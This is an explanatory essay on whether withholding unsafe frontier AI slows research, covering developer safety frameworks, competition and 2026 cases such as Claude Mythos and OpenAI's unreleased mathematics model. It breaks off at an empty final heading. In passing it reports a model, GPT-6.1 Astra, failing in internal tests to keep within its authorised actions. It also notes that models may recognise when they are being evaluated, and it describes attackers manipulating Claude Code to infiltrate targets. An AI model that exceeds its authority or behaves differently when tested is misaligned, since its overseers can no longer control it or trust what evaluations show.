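# Does refusing to release AI that cannot be made safe slow beneficial research?

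## What does the principle ask of an AI developer?

The release principle is that a developer should not release an AI system that it cannot yet make safe. Companies that build advanced AI often say they will not do so. The principle matters mostly for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far, because their misuse or malfunction could do the most harm. These are also the models researchers most want to use, so critics argue that the principle holds back useful research. Defenders answer that research can continue while release waits. The dispute is hard to settle as stated, because developers have meant different things by holding a model back and "research" covers at least three activities.

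### The stages of a model's life

In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns from a very large body of data. Hardly anyone uses the model during this stage, apart from engineers who watch the run and test saved copies. The developer can stop the run at any time, but someone could still steal the model weights it has already produced. Weights are the numbers that encode a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. The evaluation organisation METR observed in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that this makes training much harder to reverse than use.

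Later training turns the raw model into one that follows instructions and works through tasks. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens behaviour that scores well. The only users are still the developer's own researchers, but the model now runs programs and operates tools. According to *Managing frontier AI risk*, a November 2026 account by OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, the company contains its models in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) at this stage. A developer can go back to an earlier saved copy of the model, but it cannot undo anything the model did outside the sandbox.

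The next stage is internal deployment, the use of a model for real work inside the company that built it. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the same OpenAI document, adds that staff can now give a model access to the internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. The company can withdraw the model from its staff at once, but any code it wrote and any later models it helped to build stay in use until someone finds and removes them.

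In a limited release, the developer gives access to selected outsiders, such as safety testers or firms that defend computer networks. It knows who they are and can cut any of them off. A general release opens the model to the public or to any paying customer. The weights normally stay on the developer's own servers, so it can still take the model down. METR grants that doing so ends the risk of further misuse by customers, though it does not undo harm already done.

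Some developers also publish the weights. Anyone can then copy the model, run it unsupervised and train away its safeguards, and the developer's later decisions will not affect those copies.

A developer can end internal use or switch off a public service, but weights can leak from the day they exist, so a model does not become steadily harder to recall as it moves toward general release. A developer that worries mainly about misuse by customers will examine general release most closely, but one that worries about theft has to decide before pretraining whether to go ahead.

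### A narrow form and a broad form

The narrow form of the release principle requires only that a developer not release AI that cannot be made safe. The broad form also rules out training AI or deploying it internally when the developer cannot do so safely.

The narrow form resembles the rules for ordinary products. METR cites crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys, where the danger falls mainly on the buyer and a test before sale can catch it. The narrow form allows a developer to train a model it cannot make safe, let its own staff use the model, and build a successor with it. METR objects that theft, misuse by employees and misbehaviour by the model can do harm before release. Anyone who accepts this objection has a reason to prefer the broad form.

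OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in 2019 is the best-known early case of the narrow form. GPT-2 was a language model that could continue a passage of text with unusual fluency. OpenAI announced it in February but published only the weights of a small version, citing the risk that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online or automate spam. It published larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with about 1.5 billion weights, in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. Selected research partners got larger versions before the public did, and the plan did not restrict OpenAI's own work with the full model. OpenAI had good reason to release the model in stages, because it could not take back weights once it had published them.

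By late 2026 developers were holding back AI at stages well before release. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reported in November that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had postponed the pretraining of its next model, pushed back the full internal deployment of a frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones. The first two delays make sense only under the broad form of the principle. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued in September that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI would like that documentation to become a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but it called this an aspiration and acknowledged that AI models may not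 allow the same rigour.

### Three things called beneficial AI research

A complaint that delays for safety slow "beneficial AI research" could refer to any of three kinds of research. Capabilities research is meant to make AI systems more capable, and safety research is meant to make them behave as intended and resist misuse. Science done with AI uses it as a tool in medicine, mathematics or another field. A given delay can slow one kind without affecting another.

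Suppose a developer finishes a model and withholds it from the public. Its own staff can still study the model and build on it, so the company's safety research can continue and its capabilities research need not lose anything. A university laboratory that hoped to use the model for drug discovery loses whatever advantage the new model has over the best one it can already get. Safety researchers outside the company cannot examine the new model.

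If the developer postpones pretraining instead, capabilities research slows, or at least the part that needs the new model does. The drug laboratory may not be affected for months. Luisa Rodriguez, a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, makes this point about a general slowdown: if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, researchers and businesses could still study today's models and find new uses for them. Safety research may benefit from such a delay. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees to safety projects during its postponement, on top of dozens of technical staff it had already moved, mostly from its pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference teams.

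The three kinds overlap. A training method that gets a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful. Developers also stress that a company that falls behind may no longer have frontier models on which to do safety research. Still, a developer can write rules based on the distinction. Anthropic now observes a short waiting period during which it does not use a new frontier model for capabilities research on its successors, and the restriction covers only that kind of research.

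### How developers write the principle down

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards its AI must have at each level of capability. The main American developers each have one, but they differ on how early the safeguards must be in place.

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025, sets two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI (2026) still described the framework in May 2026 as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. A High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical model could open new ones. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the OpenAI post that introduced version 2, requires sufficient safeguards for High systems before deployment, and for Critical systems during development as well. OpenAI thus applies the narrow form of the principle to High models and the broad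 form to Critical ones. A group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

For more than a year the rule about development had no model to apply to. Then, in August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was by then rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching thresholds it had largely imagined in 2023. An earlier critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the 2025 text's attention to models misbehaving during internal deployment, but pointed out that OpenAI never specified how sure it had to be that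 a safeguard works, and concluded that the document "isn't much of a commitment". This omission is serious because all the rule requires is that safeguards be sufficient.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is closer to the narrow form. In January 2025, METR listed it with OpenAI's framework among the policies that focus on testing before public deployment. When a model reaches one of the framework's "critical capability levels", the company reviews a safety case before external launch. In September 2025, Google DeepMind revised the framework to extend these reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Separate provisions cover protecting model weights from theft.

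Anthropic once had the most demanding text of the three. The changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the October 2024 version as maintaining a commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards", which is almost word for word the broad form of the principle. For systems open to everyone, adequate safeguards had to withstand intensive attempts by testers to defeat them, while access controls and monitoring were enough for internal use and for trusted outside users. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, summarised the pledge as meaning that if Anthropic believed its tools had outstripped its ability to control them, "they would stop building them".

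Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It argued, and repeats in version 3.4 of July, that the level of catastrophic risk depends on all developers together. If one paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends to the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, stresses that the company did not lower any safeguard already in place. The person who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but conceded that readers had easily come to see the old policy as a promise to pause unilaterally and that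 Anthropic was responsible for this.

A conditional pledge to delay remains. It concerns "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their effect on AI research: either they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress has doubled its pace, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic will delay the development and deployment of such a model in two situations:

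- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It will then wait for a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes that it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

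Neither condition looks easy to meet. Mathur reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, which leaves little room for a clear lead. The second condition fails if even one competitor is careless. In other cases Anthropic promises only that it "would strongly consider pausing". Its unconditional promises are mostly about disclosure. It must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has already analysed in public. The board and an oversight body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve any decision to go ahead that relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models create similar risks anyway.

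OpenAI's framework also has an exit clause. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reported that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. To do so, OpenAI would have to first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. A rival's bad conduct can therefore loosen a commitment OpenAI has already made, whereas Anthropic starts without the commitment and takes it on if its rivals behave well or fall far behind.

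Both clauses have a real argument behind them, since a pause may make nobody safer if it only lets a less careful developer take the lead. But every developer can make the same argument about the others, and competition is strongest when a developer would give up the most by following the principle.

The texts are also a poor guide to conduct. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its written pledge to pause, yet by November it was voluntarily delaying pretraining, internal deployment and release. In a roadmap of 19 October, it had suggested that policies against dangerous deployment may need a companion policy on the pace of AI development (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he argues for slowing it and writes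 that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely. To address the competitive problem, he proposes legislation that would require companies to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or deploying it internally, and would let regulators block training, internal deployment or commercial release. This would be the broad form of the principle without the exit clauses, since a developer could no longer cite a rival's conduct to justify relaxing its own.

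## How could a rule about release slow research?

The narrow form of the release principle does not restrict training or internal work, so it could slow research only indirectly. Critics and developers have described six ways this could happen, and they do not all slow the same kind of research. Much of the criticism published in 2026 is about slower development, which only the broad form requires.

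### Scientists wait for better tools

A rule that delays the release of a model most directly slows science done with AI. If a biologist who could have had a new model in November gets it in January, whatever it would have added to her work comes later too. The loss is largest if new models can do things that older ones cannot do at all. Joel Thayer, an adviser at the America First Policy Institute, thinks they can. Writing for Townhall, a conservative news site, he credits unreleased OpenAI and Anthropic systems with resolving hundreds of open problems in mathematics, and suggests that biomedical discovery may now be limited by computing power rather than ideas. He notes that cancer kills roughly 600,000 Americans a year, and wants the White House to direct frontier AI at it through the Genesis Mission, a federal science programme to which several developers have committed $2.4 billion of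 computing power.

Thayer objects to how developers use their computing power, and does not ask them to release the models they are withholding. He wants them to stop racing toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors that then do the same, and to each commit at least 75 per cent of their computing power to serving businesses, researchers and the public. He writes that they now use less than 40 per cent for inference, the running of trained models. He attributes that figure to "one estimate" without naming the source, and it would not prove his point even if it were right. Inference includes a company's own use of its models, so the share that reaches customers could be even lower. Thayer also assigns all the remaining computing power to the race for self-improvement, although some of it goes to safety research and some trains the models that cancer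 researchers would use next. If developers met his target, scientists would get more out of today's models but probably wait longer for better ones.

Thayer names Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, as an ally. In Thayer's summary, Zuckerberg argued that devoting most computing power to serving people, instead of racing toward self-improvement, is one of the surest paths to safety, and Meta has pledged to do so. This claim is also about how to divide computing power, and a developer could accept it and still hold back an unsafe model. Kumar's (2026) opinion essay for Time, *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier*, likewise argues against pacing, which concerns how fast developers build.

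When one company holds back a model, scientists can usually use a rival's while they wait. Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, in the weeks before Anthropic announced its own delays, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that models anyone can download trail closed ones by only about four months. These substitutes keep the loss to scientists small, but if every developer held back at once, scientists would lose the whole advance for as long as the hold lasted.

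### Lost sales leave less to spend

Developers fund research partly from sales, which depend on new models. The best evidence comes from the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026, before it sold shares to the public. More than 80 per cent of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reports, and Anthropic conceded that its precautions "could slow our capability gains" compared with those of less constrained rivals. Wang and Soni (2026) reviewed a September draft for Reuters in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. In that draft, Anthropic described safety work as "resource-intensive" and wrote that it must divide limited funds between computing power, expensive staff and safety. Lost sales could therefore reduce safety research as well as capabilities research, since both draw on the same budget.

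A developer also has to keep paying its bills during a delay. Customers pay mostly for what they use, while many infrastructure costs are fixed, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains. By 30 September, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing, while its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At that rate, the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue.

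A developer that falls behind its competitors soon grows more slowly. Anthropic's quarterly growth dropped from 145 per cent in the second quarter to 45 per cent in the third. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes much of the drop to a period when users disliked several Claude models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra, though he also mentions claims of a seasonal dip. A developer that held back its best model for long enough would deliberately put itself in a similar position.

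Still, these are statements of what could happen. Companies list risk factors partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, and Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that sprawling lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Anthropic also looks financially able to bear a delay of weeks. thezvi stresses that it held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that its share sale in November raised another $81.3 billion. Losing a full quarter's revenue, which is far more than one late release would cost, would have used up about an eighth of the June reserves. A smaller developer might not have such reserves, and a year's delay would be harder to bear even for Anthropic.

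Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests that boards check whether the company can afford to delay a launch before they approve it. They would ask the finance chief to model which computing bills would continue during a 90-day delay, what the company would still owe its customers, and how the delay would affect cash and executives' pay. If the company could not afford the delay, the board would know that it could not keep a safety promise that required one. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law does not oblige it to put sales first. It must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI, according to the cover pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

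An unsafe release can also lose money. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic told investors a serious safety incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its business. Amodei goes further and argues that safety helps sell models, because businesses want ones they can easily control and understand (Semafor, *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO*, 2025). The company was less confident in the September draft. It said it believed the market will reward safe systems but conceded, as Wang and Soni report, that the returns on its safety spending are unclear.

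### Developers learn less from real use

A hold on releases might slow even safety research. OpenAI has long defended what it calls iterative deployment, releasing successive models in small steps. The reasoning is that no team of testers can anticipate everything millions of users will try, so each release exposes failures and misuses that the developer missed, while the model is still weak enough to limit the damage. The developer repairs its safeguards and applies the lesson to the next model. Meanwhile, schools, security teams and legislators get used to a small change before a larger one arrives. A developer that keeps its models private for a year and then releases the latest has had less practice with real users, and everyone else has to absorb a year's progress at once.

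Anthropic has moved toward the same language. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced explicit references to pausing with softer terms such as "iterative deployment", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

The prospectus supports part of the argument. Anthropic says in it that some capabilities may not be discovered until after a model is deployed, and that it might then have to withdraw or retrain the model at significant expense. The September draft added that models may recognise when they are being evaluated, which Anthropic called a significant limitation on its ability to assess their safety. If a model behaves well only because it has detected a test, more tests of the same sort will not reveal the problem, but ordinary use might.

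Developers can learn things from real use of an AI that they would miss in testing, but other people can be harmed in the process. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulating its programming tool, Claude Code, in an attempt to infiltrate roughly 30 targets around the world, NDTV Profit reports. Testers could have guessed that hackers would try this, but they could hardly have worked out in advance how this group would do it. The group did get into a limited number of its targets.

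The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* criticises Anthropic for courting individual users as a route to sales in their workplaces while acknowledging that regular use could affect mental health, cognitive development and social behaviour in ways that are "not yet fully understood". Some of these effects probably cannot be studied without large numbers of users, which is a reason to study them carefully during a release. The users would have a fair claim to know that they are taking part in a study.

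A defender of the release principle can accept most of the case for iterative deployment. That case depends on failures being small enough to recover from, so it supports releasing models whose possible harms are moderate but gives little reason to release one whose first serious misuse could be a catastrophe. Developers can still learn some of what a full release would teach them by giving access to selected outsiders, who also try things that staff did not think of. Developers can also keep learning from older models. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic has put new frontier releases on hold until it gets better at flagging misuse. It can practise on the Claude models that are already public. Developers would still lack knowledge of how people would misuse abilities that only the new model has, and this gap grows with the length of the hold and the size of the advance.

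### Staff and computing power move to safety work

When a developer cannot release a model until it is safe, the quickest way to release it is to move staff from other work to safety, which slows capabilities research. The clearest example is from the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic transferred dozens of technical staff and then more than 100 others. A hundred people are only about 2 per cent of a workforce that thezvi puts at about 5,300, but this share understates the effect, because the company took most of the earlier group from the teams that train and run its models.

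There is more room to shift computing power to safety research. Wang and Soni report that in a sample week in July, about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety. Doubling that share would take about a sixteenth of the computing power from the company's other research, which would be hard to describe as a halt to progress.

Some safety work is security engineering, not research. According to UA.News, Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities during its delay, moved the training of sensitive models to isolated computer clusters and began replacing outside software components with its own. This work makes the model weights harder to steal, but an engineer who spends a month on it does no research in that time, so the critics are right that some research is lost. The rest of the safety work shifts effort from capabilities research to safety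 research, and whether that slows "beneficial AI research" depends on which of the two the term refers to.

These transfers accompanied a postponed pretraining run. Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research at Anthropic has continued and will make up some of the lost time, though by no means all of it. A developer that held back only a finished model would have less reason to move people off the next one.

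### Less careful rivals take the lead

The fear of losing ground to a less careful rival has probably shaped company policy more than any other argument here. Anthropic gave this as its reason for dropping its pledge to pause. According to PC Gamer, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. A later Anthropic report, covered in *KI-gigant ber om KI-pause* by the Norwegian outlet Digi.no, said that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause frontier development, but that a company that did so alone would only let its rivals pull away.

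Leads in AI are small enough to make this plausible. Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are so close together, and he thinks their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds a year. President Trump rejects a slowdown because, he says, the United States is ahead of China and should stay ahead. John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, told TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will slow down too.

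Trump and Strand are talking about development. Amodei's September essay, which prompted the exchange, asked for slower gains in capability, not a halt to training, according to Finance.ua's *Глава Anthropic закликає ШІ-компанії «уповільнити» розробку нових моделей заради безпеки*. Delaying a release helps rivals less than delaying a training run, because the company can still use the finished model to help build the next one. It loses customers first and its technical position only later, if the lost revenue begins to hurt.

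If rivals do take the lead, capabilities research as a whole need not slow down, because it continues at another company. Safety research is likely to slow if the new leader does less of it and if good safety research requires a frontier model of one's own. But if the new leader sells its models, scientists can still get their tools, so anyone who makes this objection has to give up part of the first one.

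Amodei's answer is the "race to the top", in which a developer shows that a responsible practice is workable and market pressure pushes others to copy it. Amodei says he asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of some practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies take more interest in the practice after a few recruits have done so. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the story but suspects that some recruits name the practice to fit in. He also notes Amodei's admission that a company can run this race from second place. If so, a careful developer could lose a few weeks to a rival and still have influence.

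The record is mixed. Within days of Amodei's September essay, OpenAI agreed to match Anthropic's promise to place outside evaluators inside the company. But evaluators cost much less than a delay, and Google kept releasing models. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, while thezvi thinks it only sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the near term. Thezvi reads the October prospectus as saying that Anthropic would not slow down alone, and that it expected to lose to its rivals unless its models came to build their successors. A month later, Anthropic announced that it had postponed pretraining without waiting for anyone else. Despite what it had told investors about a long delay, the company evidently thought it could survive a short one.

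### Rules written around large firms burden small ones

The last objection applies mainly when governments turn the principle into law. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objected to Amodei's proposed legislation. In Freedom Bunker's paraphrase, he argued that rules aimed at companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and "close the club behind them". He also complained that Amodei says much about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. He was objecting to a legal speed limit on AI that builds its successors, which is again a restriction on development.

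EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), a reprint from The Conversation, sets out the incentives more fully. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could keep smaller competitors from catching up, especially Chinese ones such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. A coordinated pause could prevent stricter laws and give the large companies time to earn back what they have spent. It could also give them a respectable explanation if their models stopped improving for other reasons.

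The large companies do have business to protect. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, the share of text traffic that went to open models rose from 13 per cent in April to over half in August, according to Yeni Şafak, although Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending there. But a motive is weak evidence about the effects of safety rules, and neither Le Pogam's complaint nor the reprinted essay is based on figures for what those rules have cost small developers. A law confined to frontier developers would also not apply to most start-ups, including those that build products on somebody else's model. It would burden the few that try to train a frontier model themselves, and the research at risk is their capabilities research and any science that would have used their models.

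A company that delays its own model while its rivals keep selling theirs gives them time to catch up, so Anthropic's postponement is some evidence against the suspicion that it is protecting a dominant position. That suspicion has more force when the same company asks for a law that would impose on everyone else burdens it has already accepted. Legislators could reduce the problem by basing the requirements on what a model can do and by paying for some of the testing. Even then, a small developer that publishes its model's weights would find the law harder to meet than a large one that keeps its model on its own servers, because the small developer could not correct its safeguards after release.

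## Can research go on while a release waits?

Most of the ways in which a release rule could slow research involve someone going without the new model. Defenders of the release principle reply that the people who need it for research usually have it already. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Most research on or with a new model requires access to the model, not its general release.
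2. While the general release waits, the developer and the partners it chooses have access.
3. Therefore the release can wait while most of the research continues.

The first premise is probably true. A public release does little for the experiments of a chemist who already has the model. The main exception is research on how the public uses and misuses a model, which cannot begin until the public has it.

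But even if both premises are true, the conclusion also assumes that the people with access would have done most of the research. This is nearly true for capabilities research, because only the developer can train a closed model further. It is much less plausible for science done with AI, because most biologists and mathematicians don't work for an AI developer or one of its partners. Developers withheld or restricted several models in 2026, and what happened to research in the meantime gives some idea of how far the argument holds.

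### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because of its skill at finding security weaknesses in software. The company first deployed a version internally on 24 February 2026, according to AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment*. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities, on 7 April. That month it also launched Project Glasswing, a limited release that let selected organisations use the model to secure important software.

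On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave a second model, Mythos 5, to the vetted partners who already had Mythos Preview (Fortune, 2026). Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* describes Fable as a version of Mythos with safety guardrails, so Anthropic's staff had a Mythos-class model for 15 weeks before the public did.

Some outsiders had a much shorter wait. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, a critique of the company's compliance with its own policy, claims that the launch partners had the model weeks before the April announcement. An unauthorised group may also have gained access on the day of the announcement, according to the blog Tech Trenches, a persistent critic of the company.

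By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. The partners were now finding flaws faster than they could verify, disclose and patch them. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, reports that Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 findings to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects, whose code anyone may inspect and reuse. The maintainers had confirmed patches for only 97 of the findings, or about 6 per cent.

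This gives the release principle some support. If patching was the bottleneck, a general release in April would mostly have lengthened the queue of unpatched flaws, and attackers could have searched for the same flaws. But maintainers with their own access might also have patched faster. Anthropic evidently thought the first group of partners was too small, because it later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. When it announced the expansion, it wrote that it wanted to shift its support steadily from finding vulnerabilities to fixing them.

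Outsiders have struggled to check the results. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release details. He also rejected the common belief that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. If he is right, Glasswing is less impressive, but researchers without Mythos also lost less than they might think. The security firm VulnCheck examined the project's public ledger after five months and found many discrepancies. Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, in bulk, so its dates did not show when each finding became public. VulnCheck still considered AI tools very valuable for discovering vulnerabilities.

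Glasswing also covered only one field. Anthropic gave its launch partners the model for defensive security work, which did not help a laboratory that wanted it for chemistry. Anthropic's own staff had more freedom. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), they spent $100,000 on Mythos Preview's output while looking for weaknesses in cryptography, and they found some. Research with Mythos therefore continued during the wait, but outside the company it was mainly in the field Anthropic had selected.

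### What the wait cost Anthropic

On 21 October 2026, Amodei answered criticism from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI in a post on X, listing nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him on the Mythos delay: "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." Amodei was defending his company's record, so he had a reason to stress the sacrifice.

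Amodei has described a similar loss of market position from an earlier delay. Anthropic had an early version of its first Claude model in 2022, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, but held it back because it feared setting off an arms race. It released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had already started one. NDTV's *Claude 1 Existed Before ChatGPT* quotes Amodei as calling the decision "very commercially expensive" and saying that it probably gave away the lead in consumer AI. He thought the delay had probably gained the world a few months.

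A developer that holds back a model may even protect its technical lead, because rivals learn from what it releases. They can train their own models on a released model's outputs (distillation) and copy methods the leader has already shown to work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. If American companies held each model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would wait roughly six months longer to learn from it, so the gap between the best models on each side might hardly change.

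These estimates are uncertain, but they show an exception to the defenders' argument, since holding back a release slows rivals' capabilities research. AI Futures Notes lists as plausibly the biggest drawback of releasing models to the public that other companies can use them to speed up their own AI research. People who worry about a race will welcome the slowdown, but it is a drawback for anyone who wants capabilities to advance as fast as possible everywhere.

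### OpenAI's mathematics model

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, by a model it had not released or named. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems in an internal evaluation and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took as much computing power as about three hours of thinking by OpenAI's commercial product ChatGPT Pro.

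Some of the claims are very large. One manuscript offers a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is for computers to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Another claims that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. That would be a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

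Research went on while this release waited. Mathematics suits the defenders' argument unusually well, because anyone can read a proof and build on it without the model that wrote it. In May, OpenAI published a disproof that another unreleased model had found during testing, of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. By August, the disproof had inspired further work, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

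It is less clear how much of the October collection is sound mathematics. The strongest checks use Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean version. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative who said about half of the collection was published without full verification. A successful Lean check shows that the conclusion follows from the stated assumptions, but mathematicians must still judge whether the result is new, whether it matters and whether the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim.

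People have to check the other proofs, and errors turned up within a day. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error in one also undermined the other two, and it revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the proofs to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious ones, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports. OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to publish the work, but the group has not endorsed the results.

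In August, OpenAI published ten results by Astra, which was still awaiting release, and Quartz (2026) reported that every step of all ten had been verified in Lean. In October it published far more results and left much of the checking to others. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found it overwhelming just to go through the roughly 40-page list of summaries. As with Glasswing, the model produced results faster than people could deal with them, so a general release would not have sped up every part of the work.

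Releasing the model would, however, have let mathematicians choose the problems. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London read 30 manuscripts related to his specialty, number theory, and thought only seven were relevant, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Only one had a formal verification. Several mathematicians suspected the model had invented some of the questions itself, because they doubted anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. Researchers with their own access could have asked the model about whatever was blocking their work and had it explain proofs they did not understand. OpenAI says it is working to release the model responsibly but has given no date, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

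### GPT-6.1 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

A developer can cancel a release without abandoning the model. Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. OpenAI kept the base model, the product of pretraining, for further training. This preserved the most expensive part of its work, and its capabilities research could continue. Its researchers also remained exposed to the fault that had stopped the release, since the model could exceed its authority inside the company too.

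Google took a milder course with Gemini 4 Argon, announcing it on 30 September but at first restricting who could use it (Business Today, *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, 2026). Restricting outside customers does not limit Google's own researchers. In the same month, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement" (quoted by Freedom Bunker), which suggests that its capabilities research had not stalled.

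Both cases support the defenders' argument about the developer itself. They are little help in judging the effect on science done with AI, because shelving or restricting a model does nothing to ensure that scientists elsewhere can use it.

### The missing comparison

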